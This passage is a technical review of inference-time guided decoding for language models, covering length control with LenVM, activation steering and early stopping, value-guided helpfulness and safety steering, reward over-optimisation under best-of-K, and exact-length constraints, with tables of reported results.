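For harder problems, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a 30-billion-parameter model, on AIME 2025. They compared LenVM guidance with ART, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained to give shorter answers, and then applied LenVM to ART.

| Model | λ | Average tokens | Pass@1 | Correct answers out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
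| Base model | 0 | 6,595 | 60.00% | 144 |
| Base model with LenVM | 200 | 5,611 | 54.17% | 130 |
| Base model with LenVM | 300 | 5,422 | 52.92% | 127 |
| ART | 0 | 5,599 | 51.25% | 123 |
| ART with LenVM | 10 | 5,391 | 49.58% | 119 |
| ART with LenVM | 25 | 5,255 | 46.67% | 112 |
| ART with LenVM | 50 | 4,949 | 46.25% | 111 |

The last column is a reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues report 64 samples per question for their frontier experiments in general and don't give a separate number for AIME. But all seven percentages are multiples of 1/240, as they would be with eight samples for each of the 30 problems. With 64 samples, the chance of all seven being multiples of 1/240 would be about one in two million.

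At almost the same length, the steered base model gave seven more correct answers than ART, a difference of 2.9 points. If the 240 responses were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 4.5 points. The true sampling error is somewhat smaller, because a model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never. The difference is still within that error, so it doesn't show that guidance beats training.

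The loss of accuracy from shortening is more credible, although no single comparison is conclusive. At λ = 200, the base model used 15% fewer tokens and gave 14 fewer correct answers, a drop of 5.8 points. Accuracy fell again at λ = 300, and it fell at every step when LenVM shortened ART. Accuracy declined consistently across the five steered settings, which is hard to attribute to chance and agrees with the decline on MATH-500.

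ART was sensitive to much smaller coefficients than the base model. A λ of 50 cut its average response by 650 tokens, while a λ of 200 cut the base model's by 984. An operator therefore cannot reuse one model's coefficient for another, even a retrained copy, and has to measure the frontier again.

The comparison also depends on whose measurement of ART is right. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, trained the model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer of no more than 8,000 tokens and 0 otherwise. In their own test on AIME 2025, ART and the base model both averaged 60.83%, but ART used 26% fewer tokens (about 5,100, compared with about 6,900). On those figures, ART dominates both settings of the steered base model.

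The two groups report similar results for the base model, 144 and 146 correct answers out of 240. For ART, they report 123 and 146, a gap of about two standard errors. Differences in prompts, sampling settings, length limits or answer checking could explain the gap, but they would have to affect ART much more than the base model. A larger test favours Wu and colleagues' account. When they tested both models on a private benchmark covering ten domains, ART's average length fell by 34% and its accuracy fell from 25.2% to 24.9%.

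Training can limit the loss of accuracy in a way that guidance cannot, because guidance can only select among solutions the base model already writes. Wu and colleagues found that length falls quickly early in training, then stays roughly constant while accuracy recovers, as the model learns to reason better in fewer tokens. The smallest of their seven models, Qwen3-0.6B, went from 13.3% to 24.6% on AIME 2025 while its responses shrank from 14,900 to 8,900 tokens.

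Training can still narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In Wu and colleagues' test, the base model solved 25 of the 30 AIME problems at least once in eight attempts, and ART solved 23. On their project page, they warn against judging a shortened model only at low token budgets, because a model that has adapted to short outputs may gain little from a larger budget. In one of their experiments, a harsher length penalty gave good results at 2,000 tokens but poor ones at 32,000. Guidance avoids this risk because an operator can set λ back to zero whenever a problem needs a long answer.

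No independent replication of LenVM appears to have come out by early December 2026. As of June, Zhang and colleagues had released data, models and a demonstration that runs in about an hour on two H100 processors and includes the trade-off curve. They had not yet released the full scripts behind the paper's results.

### Rewarding longer replies

Value-guided decoding can also lengthen text. Mudgal and colleagues rewarded replies in Reddit conversations with the logarithm of their length as a fraction of the 1,024-token maximum. The base model and the value model were both versions of PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. The researchers chose length because it is easy to measure exactly, and compared how much each method lengthened the replies for a given KL divergence.

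Blockwise selection with CD-Q values did best. It draws several short continuations, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats until the reply ends. With six candidates per block, it reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50, which draws 50 complete replies and keeps the longest. It thus generated about six replies' worth of text instead of 50.

Blockwise selection needs fewer candidates because it selects repeatedly. Mudgal and colleagues bound the divergence of best-of-K by log K − (K − 1)/K, which is 2.93 for K = 50. In blockwise selection, this bound applies to each block. It is 0.96 for K = 6, so the bound for a three-block reply is 2.88. Choosing three times from six candidates therefore allows about as much selection as choosing once from 50.

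The method depends on accurate values. Blockwise selection did much worse with CD-FUDGE, whose length predictions were noisier. This is probably because picking the highest of several noisy predictions favours those that are too high. The CD-Q value model also worked with the larger PaLM 2-S without retraining, again performing about as well as best-of-K.

This experiment did not test whether the longer replies were better. In mathematics, forcing a model to write more can make it considerably less accurate. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, inserted "Wait, let me double check" whenever Llama 3.1 8B was about to give its final answer to a GSM8K problem. Accuracy fell by 30.5 points. When they inserted the phrase only in the cases a predictor flagged as likely errors, about one problem in eight, accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

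### Prompts and activation steering

*Activation steering* also changes length without retraining, by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations during generation. Sun and colleagues built their vector from the average difference between activations just before the final answer and activations just before each reasoning step. Adding it moves the model towards its final answer, and subtracting it prolongs the reasoning.

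On GSM8K, accuracy changed by only about 1% at strengths up to 0.4, and length could be adjusted fairly steadily up to about 0.8. Beyond that, the model repeated the same steps without making progress, so any extra length was useless. A tilt, in contrast, changes only the choice of tokens.

In a broader test, activation steering did worse than asking the model for a shorter solution. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used several standard methods to build steering vectors from 64 pairs of long and short solutions to the same problems, then tested the vectors on MATH-500. The table compares a prompt for brevity with the steering method that shortened each model's solutions most.

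| Model | Unsteered accuracy | Prompt: length | Prompt: accuracy | Steering: length | Steering: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6% | −41.5% | 77.0% | −3.2% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.6% | −29.6% | 47.2% | −22.8% | 33.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 48.4% | −38.4% | 43.8% | −2.3% | 48.4% |

Steering barely changed the length of solutions on Qwen3 and Gemma. On Llama, it shortened them by 23% but lowered accuracy by nearly 17 points, while the prompt shortened them more and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Sun and colleagues got a much better result with the same model family, although their problems were easier and their vectors came from different data.

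A prompt saved between 30% and 42% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 4.6 points. In a comparable result on MATH-500, LenVM saved 38% and lost 5.1 points relative to greedy decoding. Because the models and starting accuracies differ, these figures don't show whether LenVM beats an ordinary prompt for brevity with no cap. A prompt also needs no second model and adds almost no computation. Guidance has the advantage of being continuously adjustable, and an operator could combine it with a prompt.

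### Stopping once the answer has settled

Jayabahu and Adeleke studied overthinking in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In the responses where the model's confidence levelled off, it did so at a median of about 1,650 tokens, but the reasoning continued to a median of about 3,700. The extra reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 21.0% of the development problems and corrected a wrong one on only 5.1%.

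Researchers compared the model's activations before and after the answer had settled, and used the average difference as a *halt vector*. Adding this vector at low strength during generation shortened reasoning by 31% but lowered accuracy from 72% to about 56%. The vector made the model stop whether or not it had solved the problem.

To control the timing, Jayabahu and Adeleke found the earliest point in each training solution where the model would already give the correct answer if interrupted. They then trained a small set of added weights on 24 problems so that the model produced the steered activations by itself from that point on. The trained model needs no extra mechanism during generation, but unlike value-guided decoding, this method changes the model.

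The experiments compared it with DEER, an early-exit method from 2025 that detects hesitation words and ends the reasoning if the model's confidence in its answer exceeds a threshold. Changes in the table are relative to each method's own baseline. The fifth set contains 100 new problems that the base model can answer before it stops reasoning.

| Test set | Halt vector: reasoning tokens | Halt vector: accuracy (points) | DEER: reasoning tokens | DEER: accuracy (points) |
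|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | −20% | −0.4 | −54% | −4.0 |
| AMC | −24% | +0.9 | −40% | −8.4 |
| AIME 2024 | −24% | −2.0 | −26% | −6.7 |
| AIME 2025 | −22% | +2.7 | – | – |
| 100 new problems | −24% | −1.0 | −64% | +5.0 |

The trained model shortened its reasoning by about a fifth to a quarter with little change in accuracy. DEER usually shortened it more but lost more accuracy. The comparison is imprecise because Jayabahu and Adeleke sampled several responses per problem for their own method but ran DEER once with greedy decoding. On AIME 2024, DEER's loss of 6.7 points is a difference of two problems out of 30.

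These savings depend as much on the base model as on the method. On the two AIME sets, 31% to 38% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses were unfinished at 16,000 tokens, and training reduced that to between 6% and 9%. Part of the saving therefore came from responses that would otherwise have run to the limit. The Qwen3 model in LenVM's AIME test does not produce a separate block of reasoning before it answers, and probably had fewer unnecessary tokens to cut. A 15% cut may reduce its accuracy more than a 24% cut would for a model whose responses tend to be needlessly long.

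Early exit and a length tilt also use different information. DEER checks whether the model is ready to answer, while LenVM predicts how much longer the response will continue. Suppose two candidate tokens would each shorten a response by 200 tokens, one by skipping a redundant check and the other by skipping a necessary step. A length value scores them equally. The base model's probabilities may favour the token that skips the redundant check, but a strong tilt can override them.

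### Which problems lose accuracy

An average can hide large differences between problems. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled many responses from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500, and grouped the questions by how often the model solved them. It then compared the accuracy of shorter and longer responses to each question.

Length mattered mainly for questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On these, accuracy was highest for responses near or slightly below the average length of a correct response, and lower for those much shorter or longer. On easy questions, accuracy stayed high at almost any length, dropping slightly for very long responses. On the hardest questions, it was low at every length.

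Part of this pattern follows from how the results were measured. Accuracy has little room to vary when nearly all or nearly none of the responses are correct. He and colleagues also measured each response's length relative to the correct responses to the same question, which places correct responses near the middle of the scale by construction. And a response that is short by chance may differ from one that a decoder has shortened. The findings still suggest that losses are most likely on questions the model solves only some of the time, since accuracy may withstand some shortening on questions it always solves and cannot fall on those it never solves.

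On AIME 2025, the base model solved at least eight of the 30 problems in some attempts but not others. In Wu and colleagues' test, it answered 25 problems correctly at least once in eight attempts, and 146 of its 200 attempts at those problems were correct. Each of the 25 can account for at most seven of the 54 failures, so the failures must involve at least eight problems. A modest change in how the model reasons could alter the results on any of these. Fewer questions are likely to be this sensitive on GSM8K, where LenVM kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct near 88% accuracy at 207 tokens.

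He and colleagues then tested shortening directly by training Qwen3-1.7B with a reward that fell as responses grew longer. Responses became shorter at every level of difficulty. Accuracy changed little on the hardest questions and dropped slightly on the easiest, but rose on many questions that the model had solved between 25% and 50% of the time. They suggest that long responses to these questions often include unnecessary steps that replace a correct result with a wrong one.

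Regression to the mean could produce some of the same pattern. If a question falls in the 25–50% group partly through bad luck in the first round of sampling, its accuracy will tend to rise in the next round even if the model hasn't changed. Likewise, accuracy in the easiest group will tend to fall slightly. The training reward also included correctness, so some questions may have improved for reasons other than length. The experiment shows that shorter reasoning need not reduce accuracy on borderline questions, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the shorter length.

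Under a uniform length penalty, Qwen3-4B's average response length fell at first but began to rise as training continued, mainly because incorrect responses grew longer. He et al. therefore proposed CARE, which decides for each question whether to reward shorter or longer responses. It splits the sampled responses into a shorter and a longer half, then rewards brevity if the shorter half is more accurate, length if the longer half is, and neither if they tie. With CARE, Qwen3-4B used up to 37% fewer tokens than before training.

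A decoder could similarly vary λ, shortening answers heavily on questions the model reliably solves and little or not at all on those it solves only sometimes. This would require an estimate of each question's difficulty before generation starts, which LenVM does not provide. Predicted length is a poor substitute, because a long solution may be routine and a short one may depend on a step the model often gets wrong.

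## Experiments on guidance towards helpfulness and safety

Helpfulness and safety have no exact measure, so researchers usually guide decoding towards high scores from a reward model and ask another language model to judge the results. In published experiments, this made responses more helpful and safer, but reweighting every token choice was seldom the best method. Choosing between short passages improved helpfulness more, and banning only the riskiest tokens changed fewer responses that were already safe. Guided responses also tend to be longer, which inflates some of the reported gains.

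### Tokens, blocks and whole replies

Mudgal and colleagues trained a small reward model on Anthropic's HH data, in which people had picked the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They then trained CD-Q and CD-FUDGE value models on its scores and used them to guide PaLM 2-XXS in conversations. A much larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared each guided reply with one from the base model.

Tilting token by token improved little on the baselines. With either value model, blockwise selection substantially raised the win rate (the share of comparisons won) but did not match best-of-K at the same KL divergence. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise selection beat IPO, a method that retrains the model on preferences, but again fell short of best-of-K.

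The value models' limited accuracy is a likely cause. On 1,500 test pairs, the reward model scored the preferred reply higher 70.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for CD-Q, 62.9% for CD-FUDGE and 50% for guessing. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data. The replies in these pairs were already finished, so the value models had nothing to predict, and exact values would have matched the reward model's scores. Even in this easiest case, their margin over guessing was more than a third smaller than the reward model's.

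The value model's task is harder in the middle of a reply. One more token usually changes the expected score very little, so an error in the model's estimate can easily be larger than the real difference between two candidates. Two 32-token blocks differ more in expected score, so the same model can rank them more reliably. This would explain why shorter blocks gave worse results when Mudgal and colleagues varied the block size.

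Best-of-K also had an advantage in this comparison because it ranked finished replies with the reward model, while blockwise selection used the less accurate value model. But when the researchers attached the CD-Q value model to the larger PaLM 2-XS without retraining, blockwise selection performed about as well as best-of-K.

Guidance can also add to the benefits of training. Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise selection to a model already trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights using pairs of better and worse responses. With eight candidates per block, the combination reached about the same win rate and divergence as blockwise selection alone did with 32. But with four candidates, best-of-K on the DPO model did just as well.

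### Longer replies and corrected win rates

When Mudgal and colleagues used blockwise selection for helpfulness and harmlessness, the replies became longer than the base model's. Adding a penalty for predicted length at generation time kept the replies close to the base model's length but lowered the win rate. Longer replies may contain more useful information, or the judge may simply prefer longer replies. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the replies generated with and without the penalty differed in both length and content.

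AlpacaEval 2.0, a test with 805 instructions, includes a correction for response length. A judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and a statistical model estimates what the win rate would be if both were equally long. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports win rates with and without the correction.

Integrated Value Guidance (IVG) combines two kinds of value. An *explicit* value comes from a trained value model like CD-FUDGE. An *implicit* value is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two versions of a small language model, one of them trained on preferences, give to the same text. IVG uses implicit values to reweight the choice of each token. Every 30 tokens, it uses explicit values to keep the best two of four partial responses.

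The table shows win rates in per cent. The implicit values come from the public Tulu 2 models. "Passages only" means choosing between 30-token passages by explicit value, without reweighting token choices.

| Base model | Raw: unguided | Raw: IVG | Corrected: unguided | Corrected: IVG | Corrected: passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.16 | 18.00 | 10.04 | 16.46 | 13.76 |
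| Llama-2-70B-chat | 15.71 | 21.26 | 16.93 | 20.72 | 19.32 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16.27 | 25.15 | 19.51 | 26.51 | 27.50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 19.56 | 28.30 | 25.58 | 33.75 | 32.49 |

The researchers repeated the test with a second set of guiding models. In all eight combinations, the correction removed between 5% and 32% of IVG's raw gain. This suggests that guided responses were longer but that most of the improvement does not depend on length.

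Correcting for length can also change which method ranks first. On Mistral, with both sets of guiding models, IVG had a higher raw win rate than the passages-only method but a lower corrected one. On Mixtral, tilting tokens with implicit values alone raised the raw win rate from 19.56% to 20.25% but lowered the corrected rate from 25.58% to 25.32%. These differences are within sampling error, which can reach about 1.5 points for a raw win rate on 805 prompts.

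Selection between passages accounted for most of the benefit, as in Controlled Decoding. By itself, it raised the corrected win rate by 2.4 to 8.0 points across the eight combinations, while the implicit token tilt changed that rate by −0.9 to +1.5 points. Passage selection also beat best-of-4 every time. Both methods used the same explicit value model here, which supports the view that best-of-K's lead in Mudgal and colleagues' experiment came partly from its more accurate scorer.

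Reweighting individual tokens by explicit values sometimes made responses much worse. Liu, Zhou and colleagues set the reweighting strength λ to 1 based on tests on Llama-2-7B-chat. At that setting, the average score from an independent reward model rose only from 1.24 to 1.26 for Llama and fell from 2.05 to −8.01 for Mistral. The same value model raised Mistral's score to 3.54 when they used it to choose between passages. The value model therefore contained useful information about Mistral's responses, but it did not rank individual tokens well enough for reweighting at this strength.

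### Steering only where the model is uncertain

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* keeps the token tilt but applies it only where the base model is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many tokens share the probability and near zero when one token has almost all of it. The best entropy threshold for steering was usually about 1.0, which in natural logarithms is roughly the entropy of three equally likely tokens. Choosing positions by entropy worked better than choosing them at random or by attention patterns. Steering only the first few tokens worked nearly as well for safety at low intervention rates, but worse for helpfulness.

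The safety test consists of harmful requests, and the helpfulness test uses the AlpacaEval instructions. The table compares average scores from a reward model that was not used to train the values. For nearly all models, results were best when the decoder steered between 20% and 80% of tokens.

| Base model | Test | Unguided | Every token | Uncertain tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Safety | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 |
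| Qwen3-4B | Safety | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safety | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Helpfulness | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | Helpfulness | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Helpfulness | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 |

Sparse steering, which leaves the confident tokens alone, reduced safety only slightly and improved both Qwen3 models' responses to general instructions. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, scored sparse steering higher on all three helpfulness tests and steering every token higher on two of the three safety tests. Most of the differences between its scores were 0.2 points or less on a ten-point scale.

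A likely reason is that a tilt can change a confident choice only if the candidates' values differ greatly, and a large difference at such a token may well be an error. Skipping these tokens would then remove more error than useful guidance, as the min-p filter may have done for LenVM. Consistent with this, raising λ on every token sharply lowered the Qwen3 models' helpfulness scores, while sparse steering worked with stronger guidance.

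Safety required more interventions than helpfulness, because harmful requests made the base model less certain. The steered tokens also clustered near the start of the response, which often determines whether a model refuses or complies.

The case for sparse steering is weaker than the peak scores suggest, because each sweep included many sparse settings and only one that steered every token, so a sparse setting was more likely to score best by chance. The researchers also cut off responses at 256 tokens and did not correct for length, so these tests can't show whether sparse steering limits the increase in length that other kinds of preference guidance cause.

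The value model also had an unusual training loss, which required only its average prediction over a response to match the reward. The individual values therefore didn't have to estimate the expected reward from each prefix. When the decoder steered every token of Qwen3-1.7B, values trained this way gave a helpfulness score of 5.53, compared with 3.13 for values trained on each prefix separately. The derivation of the tilt doesn't cover such values, so the evidence for their advantage is purely experimental.

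Poor values had a much larger effect than the choice of positions. In the same test, the older method ARGS raised Qwen3-1.7B's safety score from −6.47 to −3.51 but lowered its helpfulness score from 1.81 to −9.57.

### Banning tokens below a safety threshold

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* intervenes where predicted safety is low. The value of a prefix is the probability that the base model would complete it safely. The filter bans every candidate with a value below a threshold $c$ and leaves the rest in their original proportions:

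$$p_c(x \mid s) = \begin{cases} p(x \mid s)/Z_c & \text{if } V(s,x) \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Z_c$ is the total base-model probability of the permitted tokens. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution that gives banned tokens zero probability.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40. With $c$ = 0.6, the filter bans the third token and rescales the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. A tilt with λ = 2 gives 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08. The tilt leaves some probability on the risky token and also changes the relative probabilities of the two acceptable tokens.

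With exact values, the filter never makes a safe response less likely, and any threshold above zero makes every response safe as long as the first step offers a permitted token. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, so the filter bans every unsafe ending at the last token. A permitted prefix always has at least one safe ending, because its value is above zero. Unsafe outputs in practice must therefore come from errors in the values or shortcuts in the implementation.

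### How often the filter disturbs safe responses

An intervention is needless if the base model's own response would have been safe, but its value drops below $c$ at some point along the way. If $p$ is the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The paper proves this with Ville's inequality, a result about fair games, but simple counting gives the same bound. If 900 of 1,000 responses are safe, 100 are unsafe. With $c$ = 0.5, a response whose value falls below the threshold is more likely than not to end unsafely, so among the responses that ever fall below it, the safe ones can't outnumber the unsafe ones on average. The filter therefore disturbs at most about 100 of the 900 safe responses, or 11%. A threshold of 0.2 lowers the bound to 2.8%, and 0.8 raises it to 44%.

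The bound covers a whole response of any length. It is weak for prompts that the base model usually answers unsafely. For example, it exceeds 100% at $p$ = 0.3 and $c$ = 0.5.

The counting argument fails for estimated values, because a prefix with an estimate of 0.4 might really be safe 90% of the time. In the experiments, the value model separated safe from unsafe responses well, but its probability estimates were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. The researchers therefore set the threshold by *conformal risk control*, which uses held-out examples and doesn't require accurate estimates.

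They collect base-model responses that a judge called safe and record the lowest value estimate in each. They then choose the highest threshold that would disturb no more than the permitted share of these responses, α, with a small allowance for sampling. The HH data had about 860 safe responses, so for α = 25%, at most 214 of them may fall below the threshold.

The filter is guaranteed to disturb a new safe response with probability at most α, averaged over possible calibration samples. This guarantee holds for any value model, provided new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. A poor value model leads to a lower threshold and a smaller gain in safety. The guarantee doesn't limit how many unsafe responses get through.

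### When value errors change the choice

Suppose each value estimate may be wrong by up to η. The paper proves that the resulting total variation distance between the exact and the faulty tilt, for one token, is at most

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda\eta}{2}\right)$$

With η = 0.1, the bound is 0.10 at λ = 2 and 0.46 at λ = 10. It is tight because some combinations of probabilities and errors reach it.

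The filter makes a mistake only if an error moves a token across the threshold. In the three-token example, an error of 0.1 changes nothing at $c$ = 0.6. But at $c$ = 0.8, it could lower the second token's value from 0.85 to below the threshold, and the distance would be 0.375. If every permitted token had a value just above the threshold, errors could make the filter ban them all. The filter is therefore more robust than a strong tilt when most values are far from the threshold, and can be less robust when many are close to it.

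### Results on safe and unsafe responses

The researchers compared the filter with the exponential tilt, ARGS and CARDS on three sets of prompts. CARDS approximates a tilt by randomly rejecting low-valued tokens. All four methods used the same value estimates. The researchers varied each method's guidance strength and plotted harmlessness against helpfulness and against similarity to the base model's response.

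The filter stayed closest to the base model at any given level of harmlessness. Its trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness was similar to or somewhat better than that of the other methods on two datasets, and no better on the third, PKU-SafeRLHF.

Separate curves for safe and unsafe responses show that the filter's advantage came mostly from not making safe responses worse. On safe responses, the other methods reduced similarity, helpfulness and even harmlessness, while the filter caused no significant decline. On unsafe responses, all the methods did about equally well.

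The next table gives results for the filter on the HH data, where the base model's responses were harmless 84% of the time.

| Permitted needless interventions (α) | Responses unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Responses with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 9.5% |
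| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 68.0% |

The filter did not improve safety under the strictest limit on needless interventions. At α = 45%, harmful responses fell from 16% to 6.5%, but the filter changed more than half of all responses. The other methods changed every response at every setting.

The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret. Its standard error is about 3.5 points, and the judge had instructions to count compliance with a harmful request as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful. Part of the decline may therefore reflect refusals of harmful requests, which a safety filter should produce.

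The last column refers to a shortcut in which the decoder draws up to 40 tokens from the base model and keeps the first with a value above the threshold. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest value, even though that token should be banned. This is most likely when the base model gives an unsafe token a very high probability. If a banned token has a probability of 99%, there is about a two in three chance that all 40 draws will produce it, and the decoder will then use it anyway. Varying the number of draws between 10 and 80 made no clear difference to measured harmlessness.

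Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled the training data for safety and also judged harmlessness and helpfulness in the final evaluation. The value model could therefore have learned the judge's mistakes and scored well because of them. After adjusting the judge's instructions to match human labels more closely, the researchers agreed with it on 256 of 280 examples (91%). A separate reward model for overall quality also scored the filter higher at equal similarity to the base model.

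An intervention can also make a response worse. The paper includes examples in which the base model declined a harmful request and the filtered version began to answer it. Changing one token changes the text that follows, and an imperfect value model may not flag the new continuation as harmful early enough.

### The test with added noise

The researchers also added random noise to the value estimates and compared the filter with the tilt at five noise levels on each dataset. The filter had the higher rate of harmless responses in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The table shows results at the two extremes, with no added noise and with the most noise.

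| Dataset | Base model | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Tilt, no noise | Tilt, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The filter was already ahead of the tilt without noise, so its 14 wins out of 15 are not evidence that it resists noise better. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter lost six points at the highest noise level, while the tilt lost none. Each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so most of the changes in the table could be due to chance.

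The researchers also ran the tilt at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the trade-off experiments. They chose it to match the filter's threshold on an estimated average value. Because values lie between 0 and 1, this setting changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22. The guidance is therefore weak, which leaves little for noise to disrupt. A test of the robustness claim would need a strong tilt, because the tanh bound allows large errors when the tilt is strong.

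### Pushing a reward too far

Stronger guidance raises the predicted reward, but the actual quality of the responses may stop improving and then decline. A reward model is reliable only on responses similar to its training data, and stronger guidance increasingly favours unusual responses whose scores are too high.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this effect with best-of-K in *From Curiosity to Caution*. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated K responses to each reasoning question, a reward model picked one, and the researchers checked whether it was correct. They also tested a remedy called caution, which lowers the scores of responses that look unfamiliar. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses, and a large prediction error marks a response as unfamiliar.

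| Test set | Reward model: best K | Reward model: K = 512 | With caution: best K | With caution: K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, selecting from 512 responses left accuracy nine-tenths below its peak. Caution reduced the decline on all three sets. But picking the most familiar response without using the reward model did better still on the last two, scoring 11.9% and 22.1% at K = 512. The reward model's scores were evidently a poor guide to correctness on those questions.

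Yu and colleagues used no value model and did not reweight token choices, so their figures can't be used to predict the λ at which a guided decoder would start to fail. The figures do show that a limit on KL divergence is not enough protection. Best-of-512 has a divergence of at most 5.2 by the formula Mudgal and colleagues use, well within the range below 10 that they focus on.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyse the shape of such curves in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They state a theorem that, for best-of-K and the exponential tilt over whole responses, average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as selection becomes stronger. If the curve rises and then falls, the turning point is the best setting. Their algorithm HedgeTune finds it from examples with both predicted and true rewards.

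The theorem is too broad because it allows any relation between predicted and true reward. Suppose predicted rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and true reward is 1 where predicted reward is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 elsewhere. Under the whole-response tilt, average true reward is 0.40 at λ = 0, 0.55 at λ = 3, 0.06 at λ = 50 and 0.99 at λ = 5,000, so the curve has two turning points. The curve has at most one if true reward rises and then falls as predicted reward increases. This is a plausible pattern for over-optimisation, but an operator can confirm it only by measuring true quality at several settings of λ.

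## Tests of exact, minimum and maximum length requirements

A form field may hold at most 300 tokens, and a program that reads JSON, a common data format, rejects text with a missing bracket. The exponential tilt can make such requirements easier to meet, but it cannot guarantee that the output meets them. LenVM has a separate rule for length targets. This rule roughly doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's score for exact lengths, but the outputs still missed the target by 44% on average. Decoders that block tokens can guarantee a length or a format, but this sometimes makes the text worse.

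### Why a tilt gives no guarantee

If the candidates' values differ by at most $R$, then for every candidate

$$p_\lambda(x \mid s) \;\ge\; p(x \mid s)\,e^{-\lambda R}$$

At any finite λ, the decoder can therefore still produce every response that the base model could have built from the candidate sets, including those that break the length requirement.

Even after reweighting, the probability of continuing past a length limit can be large. Suppose a response has reached its limit, and the end-of-sequence token has probability 0.4 and value 0. The only alternative has probability 0.6 and leads to an ending two tokens later, so its value at γ = 0.997 is −0.006. Even at λ = 100, the decoder picks the alternative 45% of the time, because the two values are almost equal.

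As λ grows without limit, the tilt turns into a rule that always picks the highest-valued candidate, so the result depends on whether the value estimate is right. The same is true of the safety filter that bans tokens below a threshold. A value of minus infinity would remove a token completely, but LenVM's values never go below −1. FUDGE's values could in principle reach minus infinity, but only if its classifier gave a token zero probability of success, which neural classifiers almost never do. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists FUDGE among the methods that cannot guarantee a constraint.

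Guidance can fail to meet a requirement even when it doesn't rely on a learned estimate. In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) steered a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text at once instead of writing it token by token. They calculated the probability that the current draft would match a required pattern and changed the draft to raise that probability. The outputs met the constraints 68% to 96% of the time.

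### How LenVM aims at a target

For exact lengths, Zhang and colleagues replace the tilt with a matching rule. At each step, the decoder converts the number of tokens left, $m$, into a target value, $v^* = -(1-\gamma^m)$, and picks the candidate whose predicted value is closest to $v^*$.

With 100 tokens left and γ = 0.997, the target value is −0.26. "Therefore" (−0.14) is 0.12 away and "Wait" (−0.59) is 0.33 away, so the decoder picks "Therefore", although the base model prefers "Wait". Neither fits well, since "Therefore" leads to about 50 more tokens and "Wait" to about 300. The decoder can correct the length later only if suitable candidates appear. If the end-of-sequence token is not in the candidate set when the response reaches the target length, the response continues past it.

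The same error in the predicted value corresponds to a larger error in length when more tokens remain. At γ = 0.997, a value error of 0.01 corresponds to about 67 tokens when 1,000 remain but only about four when 50 remain, so the decoder can correct early mistakes as it nears the end. At γ = 0.9998, the Qwen3 setting, the same value error near the end corresponds to about 50 tokens, which is more than an entire 32-token response.

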